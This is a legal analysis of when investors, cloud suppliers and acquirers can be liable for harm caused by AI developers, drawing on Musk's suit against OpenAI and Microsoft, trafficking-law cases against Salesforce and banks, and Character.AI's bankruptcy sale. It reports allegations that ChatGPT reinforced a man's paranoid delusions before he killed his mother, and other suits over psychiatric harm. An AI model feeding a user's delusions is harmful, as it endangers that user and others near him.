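The first evidence Gonzalez Rogers listed was a March 2018 email. Altman had told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture that would sell hardware and services for training AI, and Nadella had passed them on to colleagues. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of the plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

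Scott had noticed the conflict that Musk would sue over six years later. But he raised it as a question, more than a year before Microsoft invested, and he was writing about a different venture from the subsidiary that Microsoft invested in. Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for the subsidiary that August, so by 2019 Microsoft might reasonably have assumed that the donors knew about it and had not objected.

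The second piece of evidence was notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020. A month earlier, Musk had responded to news of Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, by writing that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." According to the notes, the executives did not want "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning", which presumably refers to OpenAI. Nadella said that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

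These notes are useful to a plaintiff because they predate all but the first $1 billion of Microsoft's investment. The notes' meaning is less clear, since executives might discuss a famous critic because they are worried about bad publicity, without thinking that anyone has broken the law.

Gonzalez Rogers also relied on what Microsoft knew about OpenAI's structure. A 2016 Microsoft slide deck described OpenAI as a nonprofit and listed Musk as a founder and co-chair. In February 2022, Altman shared plans to restructure OpenAI, partly to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is the use of a charity's resources to enrich private parties.

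The restructuring plans are probably the strongest evidence, because they show that Microsoft knew about the kind of change Musk objected to before it invested $10 billion. But a charity can restructure lawfully, and the stated aim was to reduce a legal risk.

None of these documents shows that anyone at Microsoft believed OpenAI was breaching a duty to its donors. Gonzalez Rogers considered them together, and at summary judgment she had to draw all reasonable inferences in Musk's favor. A jury could have read the same documents and sided with Microsoft.

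### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft pointed to its contracts, in which OpenAI had assured it in 2019, 2021 and 2023 that their agreements would not breach any obligation to a third party. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax-exempt status did not disclose any agreement with Musk, and apparently no one testified that anyone had told Microsoft about a duty to him.

Gonzalez Rogers held that this evidence contradicted Musk's account but did not cancel out the emails and notes. H.I.G. had a similar problem in the South Bay case, where the seller's promise that the clinics complied with health care law did not keep the case from a jury. An AI developer's promise that it tests its models properly helps a backer that has no reason to doubt it, but does little for one whose own engineers have written that the tests were inadequate.

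Microsoft had a good point that knowing what OpenAI was doing differs from knowing that it was a breach of duty. Scott began his objection with the word "ideologically" rather than "legally". The ruling cites no legal advice or warning to Microsoft that OpenAI was breaching a duty, but it lets a jury infer that Microsoft knew of the breach from its knowledge of the facts.

If other judges take the same approach, a backer that knew a developer had shortened its testing could not end a case before trial just by saying that nobody had called the schedule negligent. But other judges do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and a jury might still accept the defense.

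Musk also claimed that Microsoft had been unjustly enriched, and argued that this claim required only constructive knowledge. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it because Musk had not shown that Microsoft received any benefit directly from him. She did not decide whether constructive knowledge would have been enough.

### Too late to sue

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. On May 18, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The jurors did not decide whether Microsoft had aided and abetted any wrongdoing.

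Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult because whether he met the deadline was a question of fact, as Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Even if he won on the deadline, a court would probably have to hold another trial to decide what Microsoft knew.

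Musk's public complaint in September 2020 may explain why Microsoft's executives were discussing his views a month later, which helped him show what they knew. But the complaint also hurt him, because it suggests that he knew a lot about the partnership almost four years before he sued in August 2024. Someone injured by an AI product is less likely to have this problem, because users rarely hear about a developer's shortcuts before they get hurt.

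The case reveals little about liability for unsafe development. Each side accused the other of not caring enough about AI safety, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly kept out evidence on the subject and refused to let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

An investor's knowledge of a restructuring is also easier to prove than its knowledge of poor testing. An investor has to know which company it is investing in and who controls it, so its files will contain the restructuring plans. Developers run safety tests internally, and many investors never see the results. Microsoft was unusual because it had helped set up a formal process for reviewing OpenAI's models.

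### The Deployment Safety Board

In a 2023 paper for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described how it and OpenAI reviewed models for safety. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs a safety review before its first release or later deployment. A joint Deployment Safety Board carried out the reviews, using processes the companies had established in 2021. By the time of the paper, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

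For each review, staff prepared "detailed artefacts", Microsoft's term for records of how the two companies had identified, measured and managed a model's risks. Their methods included adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then did a separate safety review of the model as part of its own product. Before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, for example, its staff worked with OpenAI on adversarial testing of the underlying model and then tested the whole application.

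The paper also says that Scott, who wrote the 2018 email, co-chaired Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, a group of senior leaders and technical staff that dealt with difficult questions about AI. Courts often attribute a senior officer's knowledge to the company, so it would have been hard for Microsoft to deny knowing about a warning that reached Scott through the council.

Microsoft could hardly claim, as an ordinary investor often can, that it never saw the test results for a model that the board had reviewed. The records would probably show which tests OpenAI had run and what Microsoft's reviewers had read, and emails from around the time of the meeting might show whether anyone objected.

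The same records could also give Microsoft a very good defense. If they described months of careful testing, they would support Microsoft's claim that it believed the model was safe. If OpenAI had left the shortened schedule out of the records, Microsoft could say that OpenAI had misled it. Pentalpha's position in the deep fryer case was quite different, because Pentalpha had hidden the key fact from its own lawyer.

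Microsoft has described the board without explaining who sat on it or whether Microsoft could block a release. If it could, Saris's reasoning in the South Bay case would make it easier to show that Microsoft had caused the harm. If its representatives could only comment, the board would be evidence of Microsoft's knowledge but not of its control.

### The death of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him. In December her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in a California state court. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) described it as the first case against an AI company over harm to a third party.

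The estate blames GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) quotes the estate's allegation that OpenAI "compressed months of safety testing into a single week" to launch a day before Google. According to the complaint, OpenAI's safety team objected and Altman overruled it. Microsoft allegedly approved the release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated".

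OpenAI's statement in response did not address the merits of the allegations, and Microsoft did not immediately comment.

The medicine start-up's fund was in almost the same position, because its partner knew the testing schedule was short but didn't know the results. Knowing about the schedule isn't actual knowledge of the wrong if the wrong is selling a defective product, but it comes much closer if the wrong is releasing a product without reasonable testing, especially if the partner also knew that the safety team had objected.

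The estate may not have to resolve this question. Its claims include strict liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), which does not mention aiding and abetting. As in Garcia's case, neither strict liability nor negligence requires actual knowledge. Proof of it would still help, because in California a plaintiff has to show something worse than carelessness to get punitive damages, which the estate wants, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025).

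The alleged approval may matter more than the alleged knowledge. Conway found a duty of care in Garcia's case because of the app's release to the public. That reasoning would fit Microsoft much better than Google if Microsoft helped decide whether to release GPT-4o. This makes a joint safety board legally risky for a backer, so liability may discourage joint review.

The lawsuit is also against 20 unidentified OpenAI employees and investors. California lets plaintiffs do this when they do not yet know whom to sue, and add the names later. Owning shares is not enough to make an investor liable, so the estate would have to connect each investor to the release of GPT-4o.

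### The documents the estate needs

Microsoft's 2023 paper shows that the company had a review process, but the paper predates GPT-4o by about six months and cannot show what happened to that model. The estate would need to find out whether GPT-4o crossed one of the thresholds and whether the board met. It would then want the records prepared for the meeting, any minutes, and messages between the two companies during the week of testing.

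Scott's email shows why the messages could matter more than the official records. People preparing a document for a safety board know others will read it closely and may leave out their doubts. Scott was replying to colleagues and wrote what he thought. If a Microsoft engineer had written in May 2024 to ask how OpenAI could have finished its tests in a week, that message would be stronger evidence than anything Musk had, because it would be about the release itself and the engineer would have known how long such tests normally take.

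A missing record is harder to interpret. If GPT-4o should have gone to the board and did not, the estate could argue that Microsoft deliberately avoided learning about the tests. But Microsoft might have skipped the meeting because it thought GPT-4o was too similar to GPT-4 to need another review, which could be a serious mistake without being willful blindness.

### Waiting for a ruling on Microsoft

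The estate has had little chance to get a ruling on any of this. On February 3, 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* grouped the lawsuit with 11 other ChatGPT cases. OpenAI had supported the move, and Adams's estate had opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to handle them together. Until then, the parties could not file motions to force each other to hand over documents or continue challenging the complaints.

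More plaintiffs have since sued Microsoft. In March 2026, a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft over severe psychiatric harm, accusing them of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequate safeguards (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). In July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The judge was only beginning to plan the litigation, which could last for years.

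Soelberg's estate separately sued OpenAI in federal court over his suicide, and OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit because of the case about his mother. Seeborg refused in April 2026. According to Daily Journal, he reasoned in part that a claim for failing to warn users depends on which risks the defendant knew about, and that a company might know a chatbot could lead users to harm themselves without knowing it could lead them to harm others. A message warning that GPT-4o encouraged paranoia about family members would therefore help Adams's estate much more than one about suicide.

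## Salesforce and the banks: liability for those who should have known

For their aiding-and-abetting claims, Garcia and Musk had to show that a large company actually knew about someone else's wrongdoing. Victims of human trafficking can sue on weaker proof. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1595, they can recover damages from anyone who knowingly benefits from participating in a venture and "knew or should have known" that it had broken the trafficking laws.

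Congress created this right to sue in 2003, at first only against traffickers. According to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, Congress extended it in 2008 to suits against people who benefit from trafficking ventures, and in 2023 to suits against those who attempt or conspire to benefit. The 2008 act also made it a crime to benefit from some of the same ventures. The U.S. Code (2010) required knowledge or reckless disregard for that crime, so the lower standard for civil suits looks deliberate.

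### Custom software for Backpage

In 2016 a 13-year-old girl, whom the courts call G.G., ran away from home. A trafficker picked her up and repeatedly sold her through ads on Backpage, a prostitution-ad website whose officers were later convicted. Her mother found photos of her in one of the ads. Backpage referred the mother to a center for missing children but left the ad up.

G.G. and her mother sued Salesforce, which had sold Backpage business software. Judge David Hamilton's opinion in *G.G. and Deanna Rose v. Salesforce.com, Inc.* (2023) sets out their allegations. Salesforce signed its first contract with Backpage in 2013 and kept working with it until the government shut the site down in 2018. Its staff met Backpage at least five times to assess what the business needed, designed software for it and provided ongoing support. When Backpage expected the government to seize its systems,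 Salesforce allegedly helped it duplicate them so that it could move overseas.

A trial judge dismissed the case. In August 2023 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, revived it by two votes to one. Hamilton wrote that a plaintiff must prove four things:

1. A venture broke the sex-trafficking law.
2. The defendant knew or should have known that it had.
3. The defendant participated in the venture.
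4. The defendant knowingly benefited from participating.

The benefit is the easiest element to prove. It was enough that Salesforce knew Backpage was paying it. Salesforce wanted the court to require proof that Backpage had paid it *because* Salesforce helped with the trafficking, a rule that a New York judge had adopted in a lawsuit over the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Hamilton found nothing in the statute to support this. A cloud supplier that collects fees from an AI developer would easily meet his test. An investor that has not yet sold its shares or received a dividend might have a stronger argument that it has not benefited.

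The venture can be an ordinary business that has broken the law, and in the Salesforce case it was Backpage's whole business, including its growth. This would help someone suing an AI backer, since most developers run lawful businesses. But Backpage was an extreme case, because it allegedly earned more than 99% of its revenue from adult advertising in the three years before G.G. was trafficked.

Hamilton did not require any link between Salesforce and G.G.'s own ad to find participation. A court can infer participation from a continuous business relationship in which the defendant helps the venture succeed. But he assumed that selling off-the-shelf software or delivering pizza would not count, and he required more than the distant, indifferent relationship in *Taamneh*. Salesforce was different because it had fitted its services to Backpage's needs. Like Conway in the Google case, Hamilton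 asked whether the company had tailored its help to the customer, not whether it had designed that help for the crime.

### What Salesforce should have known

Much of the evidence about what Salesforce knew or should have known was public. According to the complaint, law enforcement and every state governor had identified Backpage as a notorious sex-trafficking website by 2008, five years before the first contract. Salesforce's hometown newspaper, the *San Francisco Chronicle*, published at least 400 prominent articles about Backpage between 2009 and 2017. Hamilton also thought a company that keeps studying a customer's operations should notice what the customer does.

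Salesforce argued that it could be liable only if it had reason to know about G.G. herself. Hamilton rejected this because it would protect those who help the largest trafficking operations, who are the least likely to know about any one victim. He compared Salesforce to a builder who improves a brothel, knowing what it is for, but never learns who works there.

Vague awareness of a problem in the industry is still not enough for liability. Hamilton agreed with an earlier ruling that a hotel company doesn't have constructive knowledge of trafficking at a particular hotel just because it knows trafficking happens in budget hotels, even if, as the earlier judge wrote, it "might have been able to guess". By the same reasoning, an AI backer that knows chatbots sometimes give dangerous advice would not be liable unless it also had some reason to suspect the developer it was backing.

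Judge Thomas Kirsch dissented, arguing that every violation of the sex-trafficking law involves a particular person, so a defendant can be liable only if it had reason to know of the violation involving the plaintiff. He also warned that the majority had exposed to liability nearly every company that did regular, personalized business with Backpage after the public accusations.

His reading of the text is possible but not very convincing. The statute requires reason to know that the venture "has engaged in an act" of trafficking, and a company can have reason to know of many such acts without knowing any victim's name. His practical worry is more serious, and other judges shared part of it. The Seventh Circuit (2023) refused to rehear the case that October, but four of the ten participating judges wanted a rehearing. Judge Michael Scudder, joined by Judge Amy St. Eve, agreed that G.G. had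 a claim and that Salesforce did not need to know about her. But he thought some passages in Hamilton's opinion could be read to cover anyone with a continuous business relationship, or to let courts infer knowledge from repeated meetings that had nothing to do with the crime.

Techdirt's *Appeals Court* objected more bluntly that Salesforce could be liable because it "magically should have known" what Backpage was doing. That understates the allegations, which include years of custom work and help moving the business overseas. The objection is a fairer criticism of the passages that troubled Scudder. The ruling only let the claim continue, so Salesforce could still dispute the facts.

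### Epstein's banks

The banks that served the financier Jeffrey Epstein had more direct warnings, many in their own files. Epstein pleaded guilty to sex offenses in 2008, including soliciting a minor for prostitution. Two women later sued JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank, and the U.S. Virgin Islands also sued JPMorgan. They alleged that the banks had supplied the cash he used to pay his victims and the people who recruited them.

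JPMorgan was Jeffrey Epstein's main bank from about 1998 to 2013. According to Judge Jed Rakoff's opinion in *Jane Doe 1 v. Deutsche Bank Aktiengesellschaft* (2023), its risk staff discussed new child-trafficking allegations in 2010 and asked whether colleagues were "still comfortable with this client". In January 2011 the head of anti-money-laundering compliance asked the general counsel to approve the relationship again. Jes Staley, a senior executive who oversaw Epstein's account and was his friend, allegedly knew first-hand about the trafficking.

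Deutsche Bank took Epstein on as a client in August 2013, after a junior employee had written a memo that mentioned his criminal charge and jail time. His lawyer withdrew more than $800,000 in cash over four years, and asked several times how much he could take out without triggering a report to the authorities. In 2018 a compliance officer questioned payments to women with accounts at a Russian bank. A colleague answered that the money was for a friend's school tuition, and the officer cleared the payments without asking anything else.

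Rakoff let the participation claims go ahead, but he tested them against the criminal trafficking provision instead of the "should have known" standard. That provision requires that the defendant knew of the trafficking or recklessly disregarded it. The plaintiffs met this higher standard, so the case leaves open whether claims against a bank that had only public warnings would also go ahead. Rakoff and Hamilton, who wrote three months later, agreed on one point, that a defendant must know about the venture but need not know about the particular victim.

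The banks said they had only provided their usual services, but Rakoff thought the allegations went well beyond that. Both banks had allegedly helped Epstein's side split up cash withdrawals to avoid attention and failed to report suspicious transactions on time. Rakoff also attributed Staley's knowledge to JPMorgan, because that knowledge was relevant to the account Staley oversaw.

Rakoff dismissed the aiding-and-abetting claims because the trafficking statute does not mention aiding and abetting. He relied on *Central Bank*, as the Supreme Court later did in *Cisco*. He also dismissed a racketeering claim under Virgin Islands law, which required JPMorgan and Epstein to share a purpose. JPMorgan wanted fees, he wrote, and "would have been just as happy for Epstein's victims to escape". The fund backing the medicine start-up could truthfully say that it would have been just as happy for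 the toddler to escape harm. That would be a defence to a claim based on purpose, but not to one based on reckless disregard.

In 2023 JPMorgan agreed to pay $290 million and Deutsche Bank $75 million to settle, according to Van Voris's *Leon Black to Be Deposed in Epstein-Related Suit Against BofA* (2026).

### Bank of America and the questions it didn't ask

In October 2025 another woman sued Bank of America and BNY Mellon. In January 2026 Rakoff dismissed all the claims against BNY Mellon and four of the six against Bank of America, as Bloomberg Law's *BNY Gets Epstein Suit Dismissed, BofA Continues to Face Claims* (2026) reported.

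One surviving claim was that Bank of America had knowingly benefited from the trafficking. Banking Dive described the evidence Rakoff discussed in his February opinion. Epstein's associates had the bank open an account for the woman in 2013. The bank treated her as a preferred customer, though she had no earlier income or wealth and no way to earn legitimate income in the United States. She and Epstein exchanged more than 65 wire transfers totaling $208,000. The investor Leon Black had also sent Epstein about $170 million for no apparent business reason. Rakoff wrote that the large transfers through the woman's account were "surely enough to arouse suspicions and require inquiries", and that the bank had made none.

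This is quite different from the rule in Florida, where ignoring red flags does not amount to actual knowledge. Under a recklessness standard, failing to ask can itself make a company liable. But the woman in Rakoff's case also plausibly alleged that a bank employee, who had earlier handled Epstein's accounts at both JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank, knew about the trafficking directly. Banks have a legal duty to watch for suspicious transactions, which makes it easier to say what a careful bank would have asked. An investor or cloud supplier usually has no comparable duty to examine a developer's safety tests.

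Bank of America was due to go on trial in May 2026 but settled for $72.5 million, and no jury has decided what any of these banks knew. In August Rakoff said he would approve the settlement, according to Reuters' *Court approves Bank of America's $72.5 million settlement with Epstein accusers* (2026). He rejected three accusers' objection that the settlement made them give up related claims against the bank and others without compensation.

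### Buying cobalt is not participation

Even under the "should have known" standard, a case can fail on the participation requirement before a court considers what the defendant knew or should have known. Former child miners in the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell and other technology companies over forced labor in mines whose cobalt allegedly reached the companies through their suppliers.

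International Rights Advocates, the group representing the miners, considered the trafficking statute "tailor made" for supply chains. It suggested that a venture could mean any activity involving risk, and argued that the technology companies had close relationships with the two main mining companies, one of them Glencore.

In March 2024, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the miners in *Doe 1 v. Apple Inc.* It held that a company does not take part in a venture merely by buying an "unspecified amount of cobalt" through a global supply chain. Judge Neomi Rao wrote the opinion, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Defines "Venture" Under the TVPRA*, whose author had joined a brief supporting the miners.

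The court held that the miners had standing, meaning a sufficient link between their injury and the technology companies to bring the case, but that buying the cobalt was not participation. A year later, in *Coubaly v. Cargill, Inc.* (2025), it ruled against Malian citizens who said they had worked as children on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire, because they could not connect the chocolate companies to the farms where they had worked. Crowell & Moring's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Suit Concerning Cocoa Farm Forced Labor in Cote d'Ivoire* (2025) explains that the miners, by contrast, had traced a direct line from the technology companies through their suppliers to the mines.

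The technology companies in the cobalt case were buyers at the far end of a supply chain that began at the mines, whereas an AI backer supplies the developer directly, as Salesforce supplied Backpage. The cobalt ruling would therefore help a business that buys AI services more than it would help a cloud company. A cloud company that rents out standard servers would have a stronger argument if it cited Hamilton on off-the-shelf products.

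### BNP Paribas and Sudan

In October 2025 a Manhattan jury applying Swiss law found the French bank BNP Paribas liable for helping Sudan's government commit human rights abuses between 1997 and 2011 by handling its banking transactions, as Hon explains in *Kashef v. BNP Paribas* (2026). In 2014 BNP had pleaded guilty to violating US sanctions. The three plaintiffs, Sudanese refugees chosen as a sample of a much larger group, won a total of $20.75 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Urges Judge to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2025).

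The BNP Paribas verdict does not show how little a bank can know and still be liable, because the two sides disagree about what Swiss law requires. That makes it less useful to anyone who wants to hold suppliers of money responsible for what their customers do. A plaintiffs' lawyer quoted in The Star's *US jury finds BNP Paribas enabled Sudanese atrocities* (2025) spoke of a "campaign of destruction fueled by U.S. dollars". BNP called the result a distortion of Swiss law and said that the judge, Alvin Hellerstein, had kept out important evidence. The bank's guilty plea makes it hard to say it was unaware of its dealings with sanctioned customers, but breaking sanctions is different from knowingly helping with atrocities.

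In January 2026, Hellerstein refused to overturn the verdict and allowed an appeal to begin, Arab News reported in *BNP Paribas plans to pursue appeal in Sudan case after US judge decision*. The Reuters columnist Jenna Greene thought BNP might do well arguing that he had applied the wrong legal standard. The bank filed its appeal in February, and thousands of other claims are on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Says It's Appealing $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026). In May, SIFMA and three other banking associations filed an *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief for Amici* (2026), asking the appeals court to consider their views. Until that court rules, a plaintiff suing an AI backer has little reason to rely on the verdict, especially in a case governed by American law.

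### What an AI version would need

Congress could write a similar statute for AI, but it would first have to define the violation. Section 1595 depends on crimes that Congress defined separately, such as forced labor and sex trafficking, so a court deciding whether Salesforce should have known about a violation can rely on those definitions.

A statute that covered anyone who "should have known that a developer was unsafe" would be much harder to apply. A jury would have to decide whether the developer's testing was unreasonable and, if so, whether the backer should have realized it. Jurors who know that a child was hurt may think both failures were obvious.

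A specific duty would remove the first of these questions. Suppose the law required anyone selling a medical chatbot to complete dosing tests and file the results with a regulator. The start-up filed nothing, and the fund's partner never opened the board papers that reported this. The partner had no actual knowledge and was not willfully blind, but could still be liable if a reasonable investor would have read the papers. The plaintiff would also have to prove participation, and a fund that paid for the launch and sat on the board looks closer to Salesforce than to the cobalt buyers.

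Congress should also specify in the statute who can sue. G.G. was plainly the victim of a trafficking crime, but the toddler is less obviously the victim of a missing report. Rakoff faced a similar problem when the banks argued that only the government could be the victim of obstructing a trafficking investigation. He held that people harmed by that obstruction are victims too. A court might say the same about the toddler if a regulator would have stopped the launch after seeing the results.

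Another difficulty is that a large developer may break a rule once and otherwise comply. On Hamilton's reading, a backer that should have known about one untested product might have to pay someone hurt by another untested product it had no reason to suspect. That seems fair for a backer of Backpage, which allegedly built its business on the crimes, but harsh for a backer of a developer with fifty products. A statute could avoid the problem by requiring that the backer had reason to know about the product that caused the injury. Kirsch's demand for a closer link makes more sense here than in the Salesforce case.

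### Dropping lawful customers

The main practical objection to such a law is that suppliers would protect themselves by dropping customers who have done nothing wrong. A supplier often can't tell which customers are breaking the law. If it has to pay when it guesses wrong, it may find it cheaper to refuse every customer that looks risky. Banks have a similar worry about their customers. In *BNP Paribas Case Could Upend Global Banking Norms*, Polkes, Matsuoka and Gordon (2026) wrote that the Sudan verdict raises urgent questions for financial institutions.

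Suppliers can face pressure to cut off a customer. For example, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, pressed credit card companies to stop processing payments for Backpage. In 2015 the Seventh Circuit ordered him to end this pressure because he was violating Backpage's right to free speech. Not everything on the site was necessarily criminal, so a cutoff would have hit lawful advertisers as well. But the pressure came from a public official, not from the risk of a lawsuit, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of a statute like § 1595.

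The Epstein cases suggest that banks can also be too slow to drop a customer. JPMorgan kept Epstein for about five years after his guilty plea. Deutsche Bank took him on the same year JPMorgan let him go, after a banker had suggested that he could bring in millions of dollars in fees. These decisions came before the big settlements, and banks may be more cautious now. Lawsuits are also unlikely to show whether banks turn away lawful customers, as critics fear, because they concern customers the banks kept.

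Epstein's fees suggest that small AI developers would be most at risk of losing their suppliers. A cloud company has good reason to investigate before cutting off a developer that spends billions of dollars with it. It has much less reason to spend a week checking a medical start-up with a tiny bill, even one that tests its chatbot carefully. If the law protected standard services, as Hamilton's opinion suggests, the supplier could keep renting servers to the start-up without much legal risk. But it might then refuse custom help, including help with safety tests.

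## Buying the developer: what an acquirer takes on

Investors and cloud suppliers are normally liable only for their own conduct, but an acquirer can also inherit liability for harm that a developer caused before the two companies had any contact. This is called successor liability, and it usually depends on how the parties structured the deal, not on what the acquirer knew.

### Four ways to take over a developer

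Suppose a larger company wants to buy the medicine start-up a year after the start-up's chatbot recommended the wrong dose for the toddler. The toddler's family has sued the start-up but has not been paid.

| Route | What the buyer gets | What happens to the family's claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merger or share purchase | The whole company | It comes with the company |
| Asset purchase | The chatbot, brand and contracts it chooses | It normally stays with the start-up |
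| Purchase from bankruptcy | Assets, under a court order | The family normally shares the sale money with other creditors |
| License and hire | The right to use the technology, and the staff | It normally stays with the start-up, which may have little left |

Even in a merger, the buyer can limit its losses by keeping the start-up as a separate subsidiary. The subsidiary still owes the damages, but limited liability generally protects the buyer.

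A company that buys only assets usually starts clean. American courts recognize four traditional exceptions, under which the buyer is liable if:

- it agreed to take on the liability
- the deal was a merger in all but name
- the buyer is merely the seller under a new name
- the parties made the deal to escape the seller's debts

The second and third exceptions usually require some of the same people to own both companies. An unrelated buyer that pays cash for the chatbot is therefore fairly safe, even if it keeps the brand and most of the staff.

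California has a broader rule. In *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), its supreme court held a company liable for an injury from a ladder made by a manufacturer whose business the company had later bought. The company had kept making the same ladders under the same name, and the injured man could no longer recover from the original manufacturer. Many states have rejected this rule. Where it applies, a plaintiff would also have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, which Judge Conway accepted only in part in Garcia's case.

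A plaintiff might argue that a license-and-hire deal, such as Google's in 2024, was in effect a merger. That argument would be difficult to win if the developer stays in business and its owners receive cash instead of shares in the buyer.

### Finding a buyer for Character.AI

Character Technologies tried to sell itself for more than a year before it went bankrupt. Its bank approached about 28 possible buyers and got one offer, which was unusable. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a sworn statement by a later banker that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great."

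This suggests that unsafe development can lower a company's value even when no court has held the company liable, which would give founders who hope to sell their start-up a financial reason to test its products. But the banker was trying to persuade a judge that a short auction was enough, so he had good reason to stress how hard the company was to sell. The company blamed high development costs for its failure, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

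Disney got much of what it wanted from Character Technologies without buying the company. In September 2026 it signed an agreement that let it hire certain employees, and 66 of the 86 staff moved to Disney. Rijo's *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (2026) reports that Disney budgeted $180 million for the staff and $20 million for the company. The split matters much more than the total to people the chatbot injured, because money paid to employees is not available to compensate them.

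On October 12, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. It asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims under section 363 of the bankruptcy law. In such a sale, the buyer gets the assets, and people with claims against the seller seek payment from the money the buyer paid.

### The releases Disney wanted

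Disney bid for a non-exclusive license to some of Character Technologies' technology and for some of the company's own legal claims. It also wanted protection from lawsuits. Rijo's *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (2026) describes a proposed court order under which Character Technologies would release Disney, and the former staff Disney had hired, from claims going back to "the beginning of time".

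Such a release would give up only the company's own claims, not a family's. But state attorneys general said the proposed order also contained an injunction against claims by litigants and government authorities, and barred successor liability. They wanted the company to send a plain-language notice to people with injury claims and post it on the Character.AI platform.

Eight of the states called Disney's bid "nothing more than a veiled attempt to buy releases", as Rijo reported in *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (2026). That exaggerates, because Disney was also getting a license. Their concern about the releases is more convincing, because Character Technologies had released Disney and its own former chief executive from legal claims before the bankruptcy, when no judge was supervising it.

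Judge Brendan Shannon said he would overrule the states' objections to the auction rules, according to Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026). But Character.ai dropped a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. It also added the list of Disney's protections to its notice, which it reposted on its blog as *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

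### The app and its users' chats

Character.ai's app, AI models and user conversations were for sale separately. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. The company's standard contract for buyers contained none of them, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). Under the contract, state investigations would also not count as a serious deterioration in what the buyer was getting.

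The lead bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in Delaware on November 13, the day before Character Technologies selected it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge made the company reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bid. By then 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale. They said the data for sale included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

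Buying through a new company is common and has a clear legal advantage. If the app injures someone after the sale, the new company may be the only company that owes damages, and Octave would have the usual protections of an owner.

Character Technologies made promises about users' consent, age checks and minors in the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed before the auction, but those promises expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no promises about privacy or safety after the sale. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) adds that the deal depended on a court finding that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions" before closing.

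Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1. Its bid rose from $10 million to more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its license for $20 million. Character.ai said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs. The judge still had to approve both sales at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8, so the final terms on injury claims could differ from those proposed.

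### Injuries before and after the sale

If the judge adopts the language in the signed contract, a user whom the chatbot harmed in 2025 could not recover damages from Smirks and Pangs and would have to claim a share of what Character Technologies had left. Someone who joins in 2027 and is harmed by new conversations would have a claim based on the new owner's own conduct, which the contract's language on "user interactions" before closing would not cover.

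The hardest case is a person who talked to the chatbot in 2026 but shows no sign of injury until 2027. The buyer would argue that the order covers those conversations, but the person could not have claimed in the bankruptcy for an injury that no one had noticed yet.

The buyer will also receive adult users' chat histories along with their accounts. Suppose a user's history shows that they were becoming suicidal, and the app keeps encouraging them after the sale. The order might protect the buyer from liability for the old messages, but a plaintiff could still use them to show what the buyer knew or should have known when it sent the new ones.

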